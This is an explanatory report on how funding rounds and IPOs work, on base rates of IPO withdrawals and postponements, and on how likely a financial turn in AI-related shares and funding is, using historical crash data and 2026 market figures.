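# Delayed listings, down rounds and funding slowdowns at AI companies as signs of a financial turn

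## How private companies raise money and go public, and what a base rate is

A private company raises money by selling new shares to a small group of investors, in deals called funding rounds. A public company has shares that anyone can buy on a stock exchange. Most companies go public through an initial public offering (IPO), their first sale of shares on an exchange. When a company delays its IPO, or sells shares to private investors at a lower price than in its last round, commentators often treat the event as a sign of a financial turn, meaning a large, lasting fall in the price or supply of capital for a whole sector. The event is weaker evidence of a turn if it often happens when no turn follows. AI forecasters watch funding because training frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, depends on outside capital.

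### Funding rounds

Founders usually begin with their own savings and a small seed round, in which they sell shares, often to wealthy individuals or venture capital funds. These funds pool other people's money to buy stakes in young companies. Larger rounds follow, called Series A, Series B and so on, and each typically pays for a year or two of growth. A company that runs short of money between rounds may raise a smaller bridge round, often from existing investors, to last until the next full one. The industry usually calls any private round of $100 million or more a mega-round, but here the term means only rounds of at least $1 billion. Private companies' shares don't trade on an exchange, so the price in the last round is often the best public evidence of what a company is worth, though it may be a year or more old.

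Larkmoor, an invented company, makes software for warehouses. Its founders and staff hold 8 million shares. In its Series A, a venture fund buys 2 million new shares at $5 each, and Larkmoor receives $10 million. The pre-money valuation is the price per share times the number of shares that existed before the deal, so 8 million × $5 = $40 million. The post-money valuation is the same price times the number of shares after the round, so 10 million × $5 = $50 million. The difference is the $10 million Larkmoor received. The fund paid that amount for a fifth of the company, and the $50 million valuation also applies its price to the 8 million shares that the founders and staff kept.

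Eighteen months later Larkmoor needs another $20 million. The price it can get depends partly on its own growth and partly on how freely investors are spending that year.

| Series B | Price per share | New shares sold | Pre-money valuation | Post-money valuation | Value of the first fund's shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up round | $10 | 2 million | $100 million | $120 million | $20 million |
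| Flat round | $5 | 4 million | $50 million | $70 million | $10 million |
| Down round | $4 | 5 million | $40 million | $60 million | $8 million |

A down round is a round at a lower price per share than the previous one. The post-money valuation can still rise, as in the bottom row, where Larkmoor is valued at $60 million, $10 million more than after its Series A, although every existing share has lost a fifth of its value. The founders and staff also end up owning less of the company, 53% against 67% in the up round, because at $4 a share Larkmoor has to issue more shares to raise the same sum. Companies therefore have good reason to avoid a down round, or at least the label, and some agree to contract terms that hide a lower price.

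### From a confidential draft to the first day of trading

Suppose the Series B was an up round, and a few years later Larkmoor, with its 12 million shares, decides to list in the United States. *IPO Handbook*, a guide by Bonnie, Chu and colleagues, who include lawyers, accountants and a capital markets adviser, puts the whole process at six months to two years. Bringing the accounts up to the standard for public companies almost always takes longest. *IPO Guidebook* (2026), by Gibson Dunn, a law firm that handles many listings, gives an illustrative timeline of six to twelve months of planning, followed by roughly 15 to 23 weeks from the kick-off meeting to the sale. The stretch from kick-off to the first filing takes four to six weeks on that timeline, but two to six months according to *IPO Handbook*. Because these estimates vary so much, a listing that misses a rumoured date by a month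 or two may not be late. If Larkmoor drops the idea during these months, outsiders will probably never know it had considered listing.

**Confidential filing.** Larkmoor's first formal step is to send a draft registration statement, which sets out its business, accounts and risks, to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. The SEC's staff review the draft without making it public. Congress opened this route in 2012 to companies below a revenue limit, and the SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded* (2017) extended it to all companies. Most now use it, according to Gibson Dunn. The staff take about four weeks to send their first comments, and several rounds of questions and redrafting usually follow. During this period, Larkmoor's managers may hold private "testing-the-waters" meetings to hear what large investors think of the company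 and the planned offering.

A confidential filing does not commit a company to an IPO or to a date, and the public sees only what the company chooses to announce. The law limits what that announcement can include. *Initial Public Offerings* (Bonnie, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes a permitted press release that gives the approximate size, purpose and timing of the offering and may not name the banks. OpenAI announced its filing on June 8, 2026. ABC News, in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026), called it preliminary paperwork to "potentially" become a public company. Anthropic had announced the same step a week earlier, according to Law360's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic In Confidentially Filing IPO Plans*.

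A company can stop at this point with little loss and almost no public notice. If it abandons its offering, the draft and the correspondence with the SEC can stay private, according to Morrison Foerster's *U.S. SEC Expands Accommodations for Confidential Draft Registration Statements*, another law firm's note. Counts of cancelled IPOs based on public filings therefore leave out companies that gave up after a weak response in private meetings. If a company has announced its confidential filing and then postpones the offering (delays it without formally cancelling), the news has to come from the company or from reporters' sources, because there is no public document to check.

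**Public prospectus.** At least 15 days before it starts its marketing tour, Larkmoor must publish the registration statement and all its earlier drafts. The main part is the prospectus, which investors use to judge the offer. It gives outsiders their first proper look at the audited accounts, the largest owners and the risks that management acknowledges. The first version typically has no price range or number of shares, as Renaissance Capital's *Preliminary Prospectus* explains. SEC staff check the disclosure but do not evaluate the merits of any IPO, according to the SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin*, a guide for ordinary investors.

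Larkmoor can still postpone by doing nothing. But according to Securities Law Blog's *Terminating Reporting Obligations In An Abandoned IPO*, a US company's accounts go stale after 135 days, and it then needs a new quarterly review or annual audit and an amended registration statement before it can sell shares. A long postponement after the public filing therefore appears as either a series of amendments or a long silence, and outsiders have to guess what the silence means. A withdrawal, the formal cancellation of a filed IPO, is easier to spot and count because the company submits a dated application to the SEC. Aigbe Law Blog's *Navigating the Challenges of IPOs* identifies the provision for these applications as Rule 477.

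**Price range and roadshow.** Larkmoor now amends the prospectus to offer 3 million new shares at $24 to $26. At $25 a share, the offering would raise $75 million and value all 15 million shares at $375 million. A $2 range is usual for US companies, though the final price may fall outside it, according to Renaissance Capital's *Offering Range*. The chief executive and the finance chief then go on the roadshow, a tour of meetings with possible buyers, some by video. It lasts seven to ten trading days in Bonnie and colleagues' timeline, and can include 80 or more one-to-one meetings. The public can see the price range and usually a recorded version of the presentation.

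In **book-building**, the banks collect investors' orders in a "book" while the managers travel. One fund might want 5% of the offering at $24, only 2% at $26 and nothing above that. The orders aren't binding, and both sides bluff. Bonnie and colleagues write that the keenest institutions conventionally ask for 10% of the shares at any price and would be unpleasantly surprised to receive that many. Orders for 15 to 20 times the shares on offer are not uncommon in a technology IPO, compared with five or six times for an industrial company. A press report that a technology listing is "three times oversubscribed" may therefore be bad news. The book is private, so the public has to infer demand from leaks and changes to the price range.

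If orders are weak, Larkmoor can lower the price range, sell fewer shares, or postpone or withdraw the listing. *Companies trim, delay IPOs in 2026 as volatility tests valuations* (The Financial Express, 2026) describes two companies that made different choices early that year. Clear Street, a Wall Street broker, cut its fundraising target by 65% and postponed its listing a few hours later, citing "market conditions". Agibank, a Brazilian financial technology company, had offered about 43.6 million shares at $15 to $18. It sold 20 million at $12 and raised $240 million, about a third of what the original offer would have raised at the middle of its price range. Both companies cut their original terms sharply, but a count of postponed listings would include only Clear Street.

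**Pricing.** On the last day of the roadshow, the SEC declares the registration statement effective, which allows the company to sell its shares. After the market closes that evening, the banks recommend a price and Larkmoor decides. They normally aim to set it somewhat below the price at which the shares will trade, to reward the first buyers for taking a risk on an untested stock. The discount can be 15% or more if the company is hard to value. Larkmoor settles on $25 and signs the underwriting agreement, under which the banks buy the shares and pass them on to investors. Bonnie and colleagues call it an odd feature of US listings that the two sides can work together for months or years before this without a written contract. Either side can walk away until the agreement is signed, after which Larkmoor is bound to sell and can no longer postpone the listing.

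**First trading day.** The shares start trading on the exchange the next morning, which gives them their first public market price. The median company that listed in 2025 closed its first day 5% above its offering price, compared with less than 1% in 2024, according to the law firm WilmerHale's annual *2026 IPO Report* (2026). Early prices call for some caution because the banks can buy shares to keep the price from falling, and the SEC warns that it may drop well below the offering price once they stop. Founders and early investors have also usually agreed not to sell for about 180 days, so only a small part of the company is being traded.

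### Base rates, reference classes and likelihood ratios

A base rate is how often an event happens in a defined group of comparable cases, called the reference class. Suppose it rains in a certain town on 20 days out of 100. Someone who knows nothing else about tomorrow should put the chance of rain at 20%. If tomorrow is in November, and it rains on 40% of November days, then November days are a better reference class and 40% is a better starting point. But a reference class can be too narrow. If only five past days were the third Tuesday of November after a dry October, the rate of rain on those days would mostly reflect chance.

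Over the whole year, 80% of this town's rainy days start dark, but so do 40% of its dry days. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a sign when the event is coming, divided by its probability when the event is not coming. Here it is 80 ÷ 40, or 2, so a dark morning is modest evidence of rain. A ratio of 1 would make it no evidence at all. Out of 100 days, 16 of the 20 rainy days start dark and 32 of the 80 dry days do too, so false alarms outnumber hits two to one. People who think back only over the rainy days will trust the sign far too much, because they will remember that 16 out of 20 began dark.

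Much the same can happen when a postponed IPO is treated as a sign of a financial turn. To calculate a likelihood ratio, we need to know how often companies postpone listings in years when nothing much goes wrong, as well as how often they do so shortly before a crash. Examples from before a crash are easy to find in hindsight. Choosing a reference class is also difficult. A very large AI company has little in common with the typical small listing, but there are few IPOs of similar size to compare it with. WilmerHale counted just four IPOs of $1 billion or more in 2024 and 10 in 2025, and only 26 even in the boom year of 2021. If the reference class for 2024 had consisted of those four IPOs, adding one postponed IPO would have raised the postponement rate from zero to 20%.

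## What counts as a financial turn and how often one comes

False alarms can be counted only after deciding how large a fall counts as a financial turn. The PHLX Semiconductor Index, which tracks 30 chip companies, fell 20.6% in July 2026, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (Ehsan, 2026). By October 6 it had climbed back to 13,217.82 (EconoTimes, 2026, *PHLX Semiconductor Index Rises 1.6%, Still 14.4% Below Oct. 6 Close*), less than 10% below its June record. If the threshold were a 20% fall, July would have counted as a turn and any AI listing postponed that spring as a correct warning. The same postponement would still have looked like a false alarm in early October if the threshold were 40%.

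### Three definitions and four episodes

The simplest definition of a financial turn is a fall of a set size in AI-related shares. Share prices are public and change daily, so such a fall is quick to detect. But OpenAI and Anthropic have no listed shares, so shares in chipmakers and other suppliers have to stand in for them. Shares can also drop steeply and recover while private investors keep investing as before.

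A fall in venture investment over several quarters more closely reflects the supply of capital, which is what matters for young companies, but it is slower and harder to measure. Data firms publish weeks after the quarter ends, revise their figures and disagree about which deals to include, and one very large round can hide a slump in other deals.

The other possible definition of a financial turn is a closed IPO market, which is easy to count once "closed" has a numerical threshold, such as at most half as many IPOs as the year before. The annual counts in Ritter (2025), *Initial Public Offerings: Updated Statistics*, meet that threshold in six of the 44 years from 1981 to 2024: 1982, 1984, 1988, 2001, 2008 and 2022. Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, excludes shell companies, penny stocks and several other kinds of offering. He counts 72 IPOs in 2024, while the broadest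 definition gives at least 221, so a forecaster has to use the same source throughout.

The table applies all three measures to four episodes. AI companies were too small a group to track in most of these episodes, so the share column uses the Nasdaq Composite, a broad index with many technology companies. The venture figures are approximate because the data firms' totals differ.

| Episode | Nasdaq Composite, peak to low | US venture investment | US IPOs in Ritter's count |
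|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–02 | −78%, March 2000 to October 2002 | About −80%, 2000 to 2002 | 380 to 80 (−79%), 2000 to 2001 |
| 2008–09 | −56%, October 2007 to March 2009 | About −30%, 2008 to 2009 | 159 to 21 (−87%), 2007 to 2008 |
| 2015–16 | −18%, July 2015 to February 2016 | About −10%, 2015 to 2016 | 206 to 118 (−43%), 2014 to 2015, then 75 in 2016 |
| 2022–23 | −36%, November 2021 to December 2022 | About −50%, 2021 to 2023 | 311 to 38 (−88%), 2021 to 2022 |

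The dot-com bust and the financial crisis qualify as financial turns by almost any threshold. The other two episodes are harder to classify. In 2022–23 venture investment halved and the IPO market nearly closed, but the Nasdaq Composite fell less than 40%. Chip shares lost more than 40% in 2022, so under a share-price definition, whether the episode counts depends on which index the forecaster picked.

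In 2015–16 share prices had an ordinary correction and venture funding dipped, but the number of IPOs fell two years in a row, to just over a third of its 2014 level. A rule that compared each year's IPO count with the count two years earlier would count 2016 as a closed market. It would also count 1998, when 283 companies listed, down from 677 in 1996. Anyone who took 1998 for the end of the boom was much too early, because the companies that listed in 1999 raised nearly twice as much as those that listed in 1998.

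Relying on shares alone has the same weakness. Ehsan lists the earlier times when the chip index lost more than 10% in two consecutive months: 2000, 2002, 2004 and 2008. Three of those years were part of the two big busts, but in 2004 the number of US IPOs rose from 63 to 173.

A combined test is less easily fooled. A financial turn in AI, as the term is used from here on, means that at least two of these three conditions hold within the same twelve months:

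- an index of AI-related shares ends a month at least 40% below its peak;
- venture investment in AI companies is at least 30% lower than in the twelve months before;
- the number of US IPOs is at most half that of the twelve months before.

With technology shares and total venture investment as proxies for AI, 2000–02, 2008–09 and 2022–23 count as financial turns, but 2015–16 does not. The thresholds are a matter of choice, and someone who thinks 2015–16 was a real turn would need to lower them and expect more turns.

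A turn also has to last. A user commenting on *Will the AI bubble pop by x date*, a question on the forecasting site Manifold, suggests requiring a fall of 40% with no more than half of it recovered within a year. This rule would exclude the financial crisis, because the Nasdaq Composite regained half of its loss within about six months of the March 2009 low. The combined test instead requires at least one of its two conditions to cover a full year of investment or listings, which serves much the same purpose but still counts 2008–09.

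### What happened after an industry's shares doubled

Share prices have by far the longest record of the three measures, long enough to count what followed past booms. Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018), in *Bubbles for Fama*, used it to test a claim by the economist Eugene Fama, who doubts that anyone can identify bubbles in advance. They sorted US shares into 48 industries and looked for every case between 1928 and 2012 of an industry returning at least 100% over two years, both before and after subtracting the market's return. The industry also had to be up at least 50% over five years, which screens out recoveries from a slump. They counted only the first month in which an industry qualified, then excluded that industry for two years.

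Forty cases passed. Greenwood and colleagues defined a crash as a fall of at least 40% from any point in the following two years, and 21 of the 40 industries crashed, or 53%. The rate for any two-year period, boom or no boom, was 14%. They then repeated the exercise on broader sectors outside the United States, where 53 of 107 run-ups ended in a crash, against 24% for any two years. Crashes were more common after bigger rises:

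| Minimum two-year rise, both outright and net of the market | US run-ups | Share that crashed | Run-ups abroad | Share that crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 237 | 36% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | 153 | 42% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 107 | 50% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | 74 | 53% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | 51 | 67% |

Fama was right about average returns, though. The 40 US industries returned 7% on average over the next year and nothing over two years, about the same as the market. Those that avoided a crash gained 46% over the two years, which offset the losses of the rest. Software shares qualified three times. They rose 128% in the two years after August 1978 and 42% after October 1992, but after March 1999 they fell 60% from their peak. The industries that did crash rose another 30% on average beforehand, over about six months, so an investor who correctly predicted the crash would typically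 have looked wrong for that long.

Some features made a crash more likely. In the US run-ups that crashed, more of the price rise had come in the second of the two years, volatility had increased, and younger companies had outperformed older ones. In the past year, 34% of companies had gone public or increased their share count by at least 5%, compared with 22% in the run-ups that did not crash. The whole stock market also tended to be more expensive relative to earnings. Neither heavy trading nor sales growth distinguished the two groups, so fast-growing revenue is weak evidence that a boom will not end in a crash.

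These results rest on only 40 cases. Greenwood and colleagues tested 11 features, and some would stand out by luck. Under the strictest correction they discuss, a feature needs a t-statistic (the difference between the groups divided by its standard error) of about 3.01 to pass at the usual 5% level. The strongest feature, the timing of the price rise, falls just short at 2.99. The cases also overlap in time. Judging by their dates, the 21 crashes fall into about eight periods, and five of the crashes come from 1999–2000 alone. The 53% crash rate is the best available figure, but the true rate could plausibly be 40% or 65%.

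### Whether AI shares meet the entry condition

The chip index did not meet it in mid-2024. The index had risen about 115% in two years, but the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, had gained about 44%, which left a rise of some 70 points net of the market. Two years later, the chip index almost certainly did meet it. It rose from 7,083.13 at the end of 2025 to a record close of 14,634.72 on June 22, 2026, roughly 165% above its mid-2024 level, while the S&P 500 had gained around 40% since mid-2024.

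The match with *Bubbles for Fama* is imperfect because the chip index limits the weight of its largest members, whereas Greenwood and colleagues weighted companies by their full market value. Ehsan (2026) reports in *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* that Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, makes up only 6% of one large chip fund and 17% of another. It would count for much more in an uncapped portfolio. Nvidia's shares rose about eightfold in the two years to mid-2024, so such a portfolio may well have met the paper's threshold then, and its two-year period would have started earlier.

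Chip shares have since crashed on daily prices, but not on the monthly returns that Greenwood and colleagues used. The index closed at 8,408.59 on November 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026). That was 42.5% below the record, enough to count as a crash. The lowest month-end close so far, on November 30, was 35.5% below the record, which is not enough, but the two-year window stays open until about the middle of 2028. Chip shares also lost at least 20% in July alone, which is a warning sign because 17 of the 21 industries that crashed in Greenwood and colleagues' data had a monthly loss that large on the way down.

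### What forecasting sites ask

People have been betting on an AI bust for some time, but on quite different events. Polymarket, where traders stake real money, has a market that pays out only if at least three of six listed events occur within 90 days. According to a copy of the terms in Accrue's *AI bubble burst by...?*, the list includes a 50% fall in Nvidia's shares from their peak, a 40% fall in the chip fund SOXX, a bankruptcy of OpenAI or Anthropic, and a takeover of OpenAI. On October 10, 2026, traders put the chance of a burst by the end of the year at 6%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026). Most of the autumn decline in chip shares came after that. SOXX probably crossed its threshold around November 20, but at least two more of the listed events would have to occur within the same 90 days for the market to pay out.

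Manifold's question *AI bubble pops in 2026?* is much easier to satisfy. It requires either a sustained 20% fall over three months in the "Magnificent Seven", a group of giant US technology companies, or a 15% fall in the Nasdaq-100 index that the major financial press blames on an AI bust. The play-money odds were 25% in one undated reading.

Another question, *Will the AI bubble pop before 2028*, is unusual in including private funding. Two consecutive quarters of lower AI venture investment and valuations would meet one condition, but at least three major news outlets must also call the event an AI crash or something similar. One commenter worried that a brief scare could settle the question if a few newspapers described it that way. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the current AI bubble burst before the next midterm elections* (2025) proposed a 30% fall in shares "such as Nvidia,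 Anthropic" as a test, although Anthropic has no daily share price. On Metaculus, Dumbledores_Army's (2024) question about a Magnificent Seven bubble stood at 2% in November 2025, but it had only weeks left.

None of these prices can be used directly as a twelve-month starting probability. At a constant level of risk, Polymarket's 6% would imply about 24% over a year, which is surprisingly high for such a demanding list of events. But bettors often overpay for long shots, and extending a three-month bet to a year turns a small overpayment into a large one.

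### Falling investment and slowing progress

Polymarket's list also includes a fall to $1.00 in the rental price of the H100, an Nvidia chip released in 2022. The price could fall that far because demand for computing had collapsed, or because newer chips did the same work for less. In the second case, the "bust" would partly reflect technical progress.

A turn is a financial event, and AI capabilities may follow a different course for a year or more. Laboratories train models on chips that were ordered and paid for earlier. Nvidia's revenue for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026 was $115.8 billion, 103% more than a year before, even though chip shares fell 15% that October. Those chips can still be used to train and run models if share prices fall. A lasting shortage of capital would affect capabilities later, as companies ordered fewer chips, cancelled data centres and stopped expanding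 training runs, though better methods could offset some of the effect. Internet use kept growing after the dot-com bust, even though many internet companies failed.

A slowdown in capabilities could also come before a financial turn, if disappointing new models led investors to pull back. Forecasters of AI progress should track it directly, by testing what models can do, and use a financial turn only as evidence about how much computing power laboratories will be able to afford later.

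### A starting probability

Under the combined definition, three turns began in the 25 years from 2000 to 2024, a rate of 12% a year. None of the IPO slumps of the 1980s clearly qualifies, though venture records from that time are limited. If none does, the rate from 1981 to 2024 is three in 44 years, or about 7% a year.

Those rates describe technology as a whole in all kinds of years, but AI shares had just more than doubled. After a doubling, 53% of industries crashed within two years. If the risk were spread evenly, it would be about 31% a year (a 69% chance of avoiding a crash each year gives roughly 47% over two years). But crashes took time to develop. The returns that Greenwood and colleagues list for each industry show that at least eight of the 40, or 20%, were 40% or more below their peak twelve months after doubling. A reasonable range for the one-year risk of a crash in AI-related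 shares is therefore 20% to 31%.

A share crash is only one of the three conditions. If investment or IPOs also fall far enough within the same twelve months in half to two-thirds of such crashes, the range drops to between 10% and 21%. That fraction is a judgement, because there are too few cases to measure it. Adding a few percentage points should account for a turn like that of 2022–23, when funding fell sharply without a 40% fall in the main technology index.

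Together with the long-run rates, this supports a starting probability of 10% to 25% for a turn within twelve months. A fair single estimate is 15%, which is near the bottom of the range because the long-run rates come from actual turns, while the higher figures depend on a guess. Someone who thinks AI is unlike any earlier boom could argue for a number outside the range, but would need to explain why the record of other industries that doubled doesn't apply.

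The range suits a forecaster in early autumn 2026, before the listing delays and the worst of the fall in chip shares. A forecaster starting in December should start with a higher one. The chip index closed at 9,362.48 on December 4, and a further fall of about 6%, if it held at a month-end, would meet the first of the three conditions.

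## How often companies withdraw or postpone a listing, and why

About one in five US companies that publicly file for an IPO never complete it. Cancelled listings are common even in ordinary times. Between 1984 and 1994, when no clear financial turn occurred, the rate was about one in seven. The exact rate depends on which failures a count includes, because companies can give up in several ways that leave no record.

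### What the statistics count

A US company that gives up a public filing normally sends the SEC a request on Form RW. Helbing (2019), in *A review on IPO withdrawal*, calls this an active withdrawal. In a passive withdrawal, the company lets the filing lapse. The SEC typically treats a filing as withdrawn 270 days after its last amendment. Benveniste, Ljungqvist and colleagues (2001), in *Evidence of Information Spillovers in the Production of Investment Banking Services*, used that date for 194 of the 1,422 US withdrawals they studied because they could find no other. Some of those companies had probably given up months earlier.

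Europe has no equivalent of Form RW. *The determinants of IPO withdrawal* (Helbing, Lucey and Vigne, 2019) notes that neither EU nor national directives mention withdrawals, so researchers have to infer one when a company files to list and then fails to do so.

No country requires a company to file a form when it postpones a listing. Some commercial figures combine postponed and withdrawn listings, such as the 190 IPOs worldwide, worth $33.1 billion, in Euromoney's *Equity market round up*, apparently from 2008. Academic samples don't count postponements. They count a company that delays for four months and then lists as a completed IPO, and one that delays until its filing lapses as a withdrawal. Postponement is probably more common than withdrawal, since it costs less and often comes first, but there is no good estimate of how often it happens. The best guide to whether a listing is late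 is Benveniste and colleagues' sample, in which companies that listed took an average of 75 days after filing and those that withdrew spent 285 days in registration. A company still waiting six months after a public filing is therefore unusually late.

Official counts exclude plans that companies drop before filing. Newspapers report some of these cases, mostly at well-known companies, which makes those companies look more likely to drop a listing plan than others.

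### Withdrawal rates

Busaba, Benveniste and Guo (2001) studied 2,150 US companies in *The option to withdraw IPOs during the premarket* and found a withdrawal rate of about 14%. In *Second Time Lucky?*, Dunbar and Foerster (2008) used a much larger sample to study companies that withdrew and later returned. Their sample covers the same years as that of Benveniste and colleagues and is almost the same size, so its withdrawal rate should be similar. The other large US samples come from *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2011; published in a journal in 2015) and *The waiting period of initial public offerings*, a study of how long companies take to list.

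Two other samples are smaller or more selective. *The Effects of Going Public on Firm Performance and Commercialization Strategy* (Larrain, Phillips and colleagues, 2021) covers Europe, and the working paper *Venture Capital & the Decline of IPOs* (2026) covers US companies that another company eventually bought.

| Sample | Where | Years | Companies or filings | Share withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
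| Busaba and colleagues | US | 1984–94 | 2,150 | about 14% |
| Benveniste and colleagues | US | 1985–2000 | 7,603 | 19% |
| Dunbar and Foerster | US | 1985–2000 | 7,442 | probably close to 19% |
| Bernstein | US | 1985–2003 | 7,182 | 22% |
| *The waiting period of initial public offerings* | US | 1986–2011 | 6,588 | 25% did not list |
| *Venture Capital & the Decline of IPOs* | US, later acquired | 1996–2015 | 592 | 16% |
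| Helbing and colleagues | UK, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Scandinavia | 2001–15 | 2,808 | 12% |
| Larrain and colleagues | 16 European countries | 1997–2017 | 3,467 | 12% |

The US figures probably vary largely because they cover different years. The sample with the lowest rate ends in 1994, before the dot-com boom, and those with the highest rates include the bust that followed. Of the 28 companies that filed in August 2000, only 14 went public. High rates also occurred well before the boom. An earlier study by Dunbar, which Benveniste and colleagues cite, found that 29% of offerings registered between 1979 and 1982 were withdrawn.

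How often companies withdraw also depends on the type of offering. In a "best efforts" offering, the bank promises only to try to sell the shares, rather than buying them itself, and the company cancels the sale if orders fall below a minimum. Cho found in *Who Failed to Go Public with Best Efforts Offerings* that 186 of 732 such offerings (25%) failed this way between 1980 and 1984.

The measured withdrawal rate also depends on which attempts researchers count. Larrain and colleagues left out 67 withdrawn attempts because the same company tried again within a few years. Including them would raise the rate from 12% to 14%.

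Helbing and colleagues compare their 12% withdrawal rate for Europe with a US rate of 30%, which is higher than in any of the US samples in the table. The gap appears much smaller in their own figures. Britain, whose junior market attracts many small companies, accounts for 57% of their filings and had a withdrawal rate of only 9%, compared with 15% in the other countries. The gap between Europe and the US also nearly disappears when measured by the value of the offers. Companies in Western Europe raised $563 billion and withdrew offers worth $151 billion, or about 21% of the intended total. The equivalent US share was 22%. Part of the remaining gap may exist because Europe has no withdrawal form, which makes small cancelled offers easy to miss.

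A reasonable long-run withdrawal rate for US companies that have filed publicly is 20%, with a range of 15% to 25%. According to *Venture Capital & the Decline of IPOs*, filings have dropped from an average of 347 a year before 2001 to 93 since. At a 20% rate, about 19 companies would withdraw in an average year, or three every two months, so a handful of withdrawals should not be surprising.

### Venture-backed and technology companies

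Venture backing makes little difference to withdrawal rates in the US data. *Venture Capital & the Decline of IPOs* puts the rate at 16.5% for companies with venture capital and 15.2% for the rest. Bernstein's narrower sample of companies with patents gives about 19% and 16%, calculated from the share of each group that had venture backing. Busaba and colleagues, however, found that venture backing made withdrawal less likely. In Europe, Helbing and colleagues found that, after adjusting for other differences, venture backing raised the probability of withdrawal by almost 7 percentage points and private equity backing raised it by about 4. They suggest that these investors are more likely to have another buyer in mind, and that Europe's venture funds may do less to reassure the market.

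Technology companies withdrew slightly less often than others. Benveniste and colleagues group drugs, computing, electronics, medical equipment and software as "nascent industries". These made up 34% of completed IPOs and 30% of withdrawals, which implies withdrawal rates of 17% for them and 20% for other companies. The difference is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. None of these samples gives a separate rate for companies raising tens of billions of dollars.

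### How a falling market stops a listing

A company's owners usually have a minimum price below which they would rather stay private. They file for a listing when they expect investors to pay more, but the sale takes place weeks or months later.

Larkmoor, the invented warehouse software company, planned to list at $25 a share, which valued it at $375 million. Suppose it earns $15 million a year, and its banks chose that valuation because similar listed companies traded at 25 times their annual earnings. While Larkmoor's managers are on the roadshow, software shares fall and the multiple drops to 18. Larkmoor's business hasn't changed, but investors can now buy similar earnings elsewhere for 28% less, so they offer about $18 a share.

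The owners would previously have accepted as little as $21. If they cut their minimum to $18, the sale can still go ahead. If they cut it only to $20, because they expect the market to recover or don't want to accept a loss, no price suits both sides.

Larkmoor could leave its filing open and wait, but it would have to keep updating the filing, which will eventually lapse. Bernstein adds that a company with a pending filing could not raise money through a private share sale or give new information only to selected investors. Weak early orders can also put off later investors, who suspect that earlier ones know something they don't. Many companies therefore withdraw long before the filing would lapse.

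Banks may be able to prevent a withdrawal when investors would pay slightly less than the owners' minimum price. In *Do Underwriters Price Up IPOs to Prevent Withdrawal?*, Busaba, Liu and Restrepo (2019) studied offers priced exactly at the bottom of the advertised range. They argue that banks had probably raised the price to meet the owners' minimum when such an offer had been at high risk of withdrawal. A completed IPO may therefore hide weak demand.

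### Bernstein's test of the market's effect

To test whether going public makes companies less inventive, Bernstein measured how strongly market falls stop listings. Simply comparing companies that listed with those that withdrew would be misleading if the less promising ones tended to withdraw. Bernstein therefore used the Nasdaq index's return in the two months after each company filed, because a poor return could stop a listing but should not otherwise affect the company's later inventions.

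The test covered 1,811 companies with patents, 323 of which withdrew. It compared each company with others that filed in the same year and allowed for differences between industries. Companies that filed just before a sharp fall looked much like the rest in size, age, research spending and earlier patents, so differences in quality are unlikely to explain the result.

The Nasdaq rose by an average of 3% in the two months after filing when the company went on to list, and fell by 6% when it withdrew. In the three months before filing, the index had risen for both groups, by 7% and 5% respectively. When the two-month return was one standard deviation lower (about 12 percentage points), the chance of completing the IPO fell by 8.7 percentage points. The effect was almost as large when Bernstein looked only at filings before 2000, so the dot-com crash does not explain it.

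Bernstein also looked at the 25% of companies that faced the worst two-month market returns among those filing in the same year. They were 10.6 percentage points less likely to complete their IPOs than the others. Since 18% of the whole sample withdrew, this implies a withdrawal rate of roughly 26% for this group and 15% for the rest. Market falls clearly matter, but nearly two-thirds of the withdrawals came from companies outside this group.

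Those falls were also much smaller than a financial turn. A 12% drop in two months is an ordinary correction, less than a third of the 40% fall in the combined test, but it is enough to stop many listings. When a company withdraws its listing after such a drop, forecasters learn little beyond what they could have learned from share prices.

Other studies also link withdrawals to market conditions. Larrain and colleagues found that a positive market return over the previous 30 days raised the likelihood of completing a European IPO by 6.9%. Lowry and Schwert, in *IPO Market Cycles*, found that fewer US companies withdrew after periods in which newly listed shares had risen strongly on their first day of trading.

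### Why withdrawals come in clusters

A fall in the market affects every company trying to list at the time, so withdrawals tend to cluster. After a credit rating agency downgraded US government debt, companies completed only one of the 12 US IPOs planned for the week of August 8, 2011, according to Bernstein. No financial turn followed, as measured by the combined test.

Companies also learn from their rivals' listings, because the orders that banks collect show roughly what investors will pay for that kind of business. In Benveniste and colleagues' data, 44% of the other companies already waiting to list in the same industry cancelled while the average withdrawn company was in registration, compared with 9% for the average company that listed. Part of this gap arose because the withdrawn companies stayed in registration almost four times as long, which gave others more time to cancel. Shares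 in the withdrawn companies' industries also trailed the wider market by 2.5% during registration, while shares in the successful companies' industries beat it by 1%.

Companies that filed when nobody else in their industry had done so for six months were 14.6% less likely to complete their listings than companies that filed late in a wave, probably because investors had fewer recent prices to go by.

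Yoon (윤, 2026), in *11월 IPO 공모 줄철회⋯실적 불확실성·몸값 부담 '발목'*, reports that nine companies in South Korea collected orders from institutional investors in November 2026 and six then withdrew their offers. At the bottom of their price ranges, the six offers would have been worth 393.6 billion won. The Kosdaq, an index of mostly smaller Korean growth companies, fell 10.7% between November 2 and 26. Two of the six, the battery materials company JNTG and the motor maker C&M, were collecting orders between November 3 and 9, when the index lost 13%. An industry source quoted by Yoon describes the mechanism in the Larkmoor example. A price set when similar companies traded at ten times earnings looks expensive if they now trade at six times.

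All six companies had weaknesses of their own:

- JNTG depended on one customer for 83% of its sales, up from 37% in 2023. SFC, which makes display materials, and KMF, a food ingredients company, each depended on one customer for about three-quarters of theirs.
- C&M disclosed on the first day of collecting orders that its third-quarter operating profit was 53% below the quarterly average for the first half of the year.
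- Adel, which is developing an Alzheimer's treatment, had no revenue in the first half. It expected 60% of its operating revenue for 2028–30 to come from a drug candidate that no partner had yet licensed.
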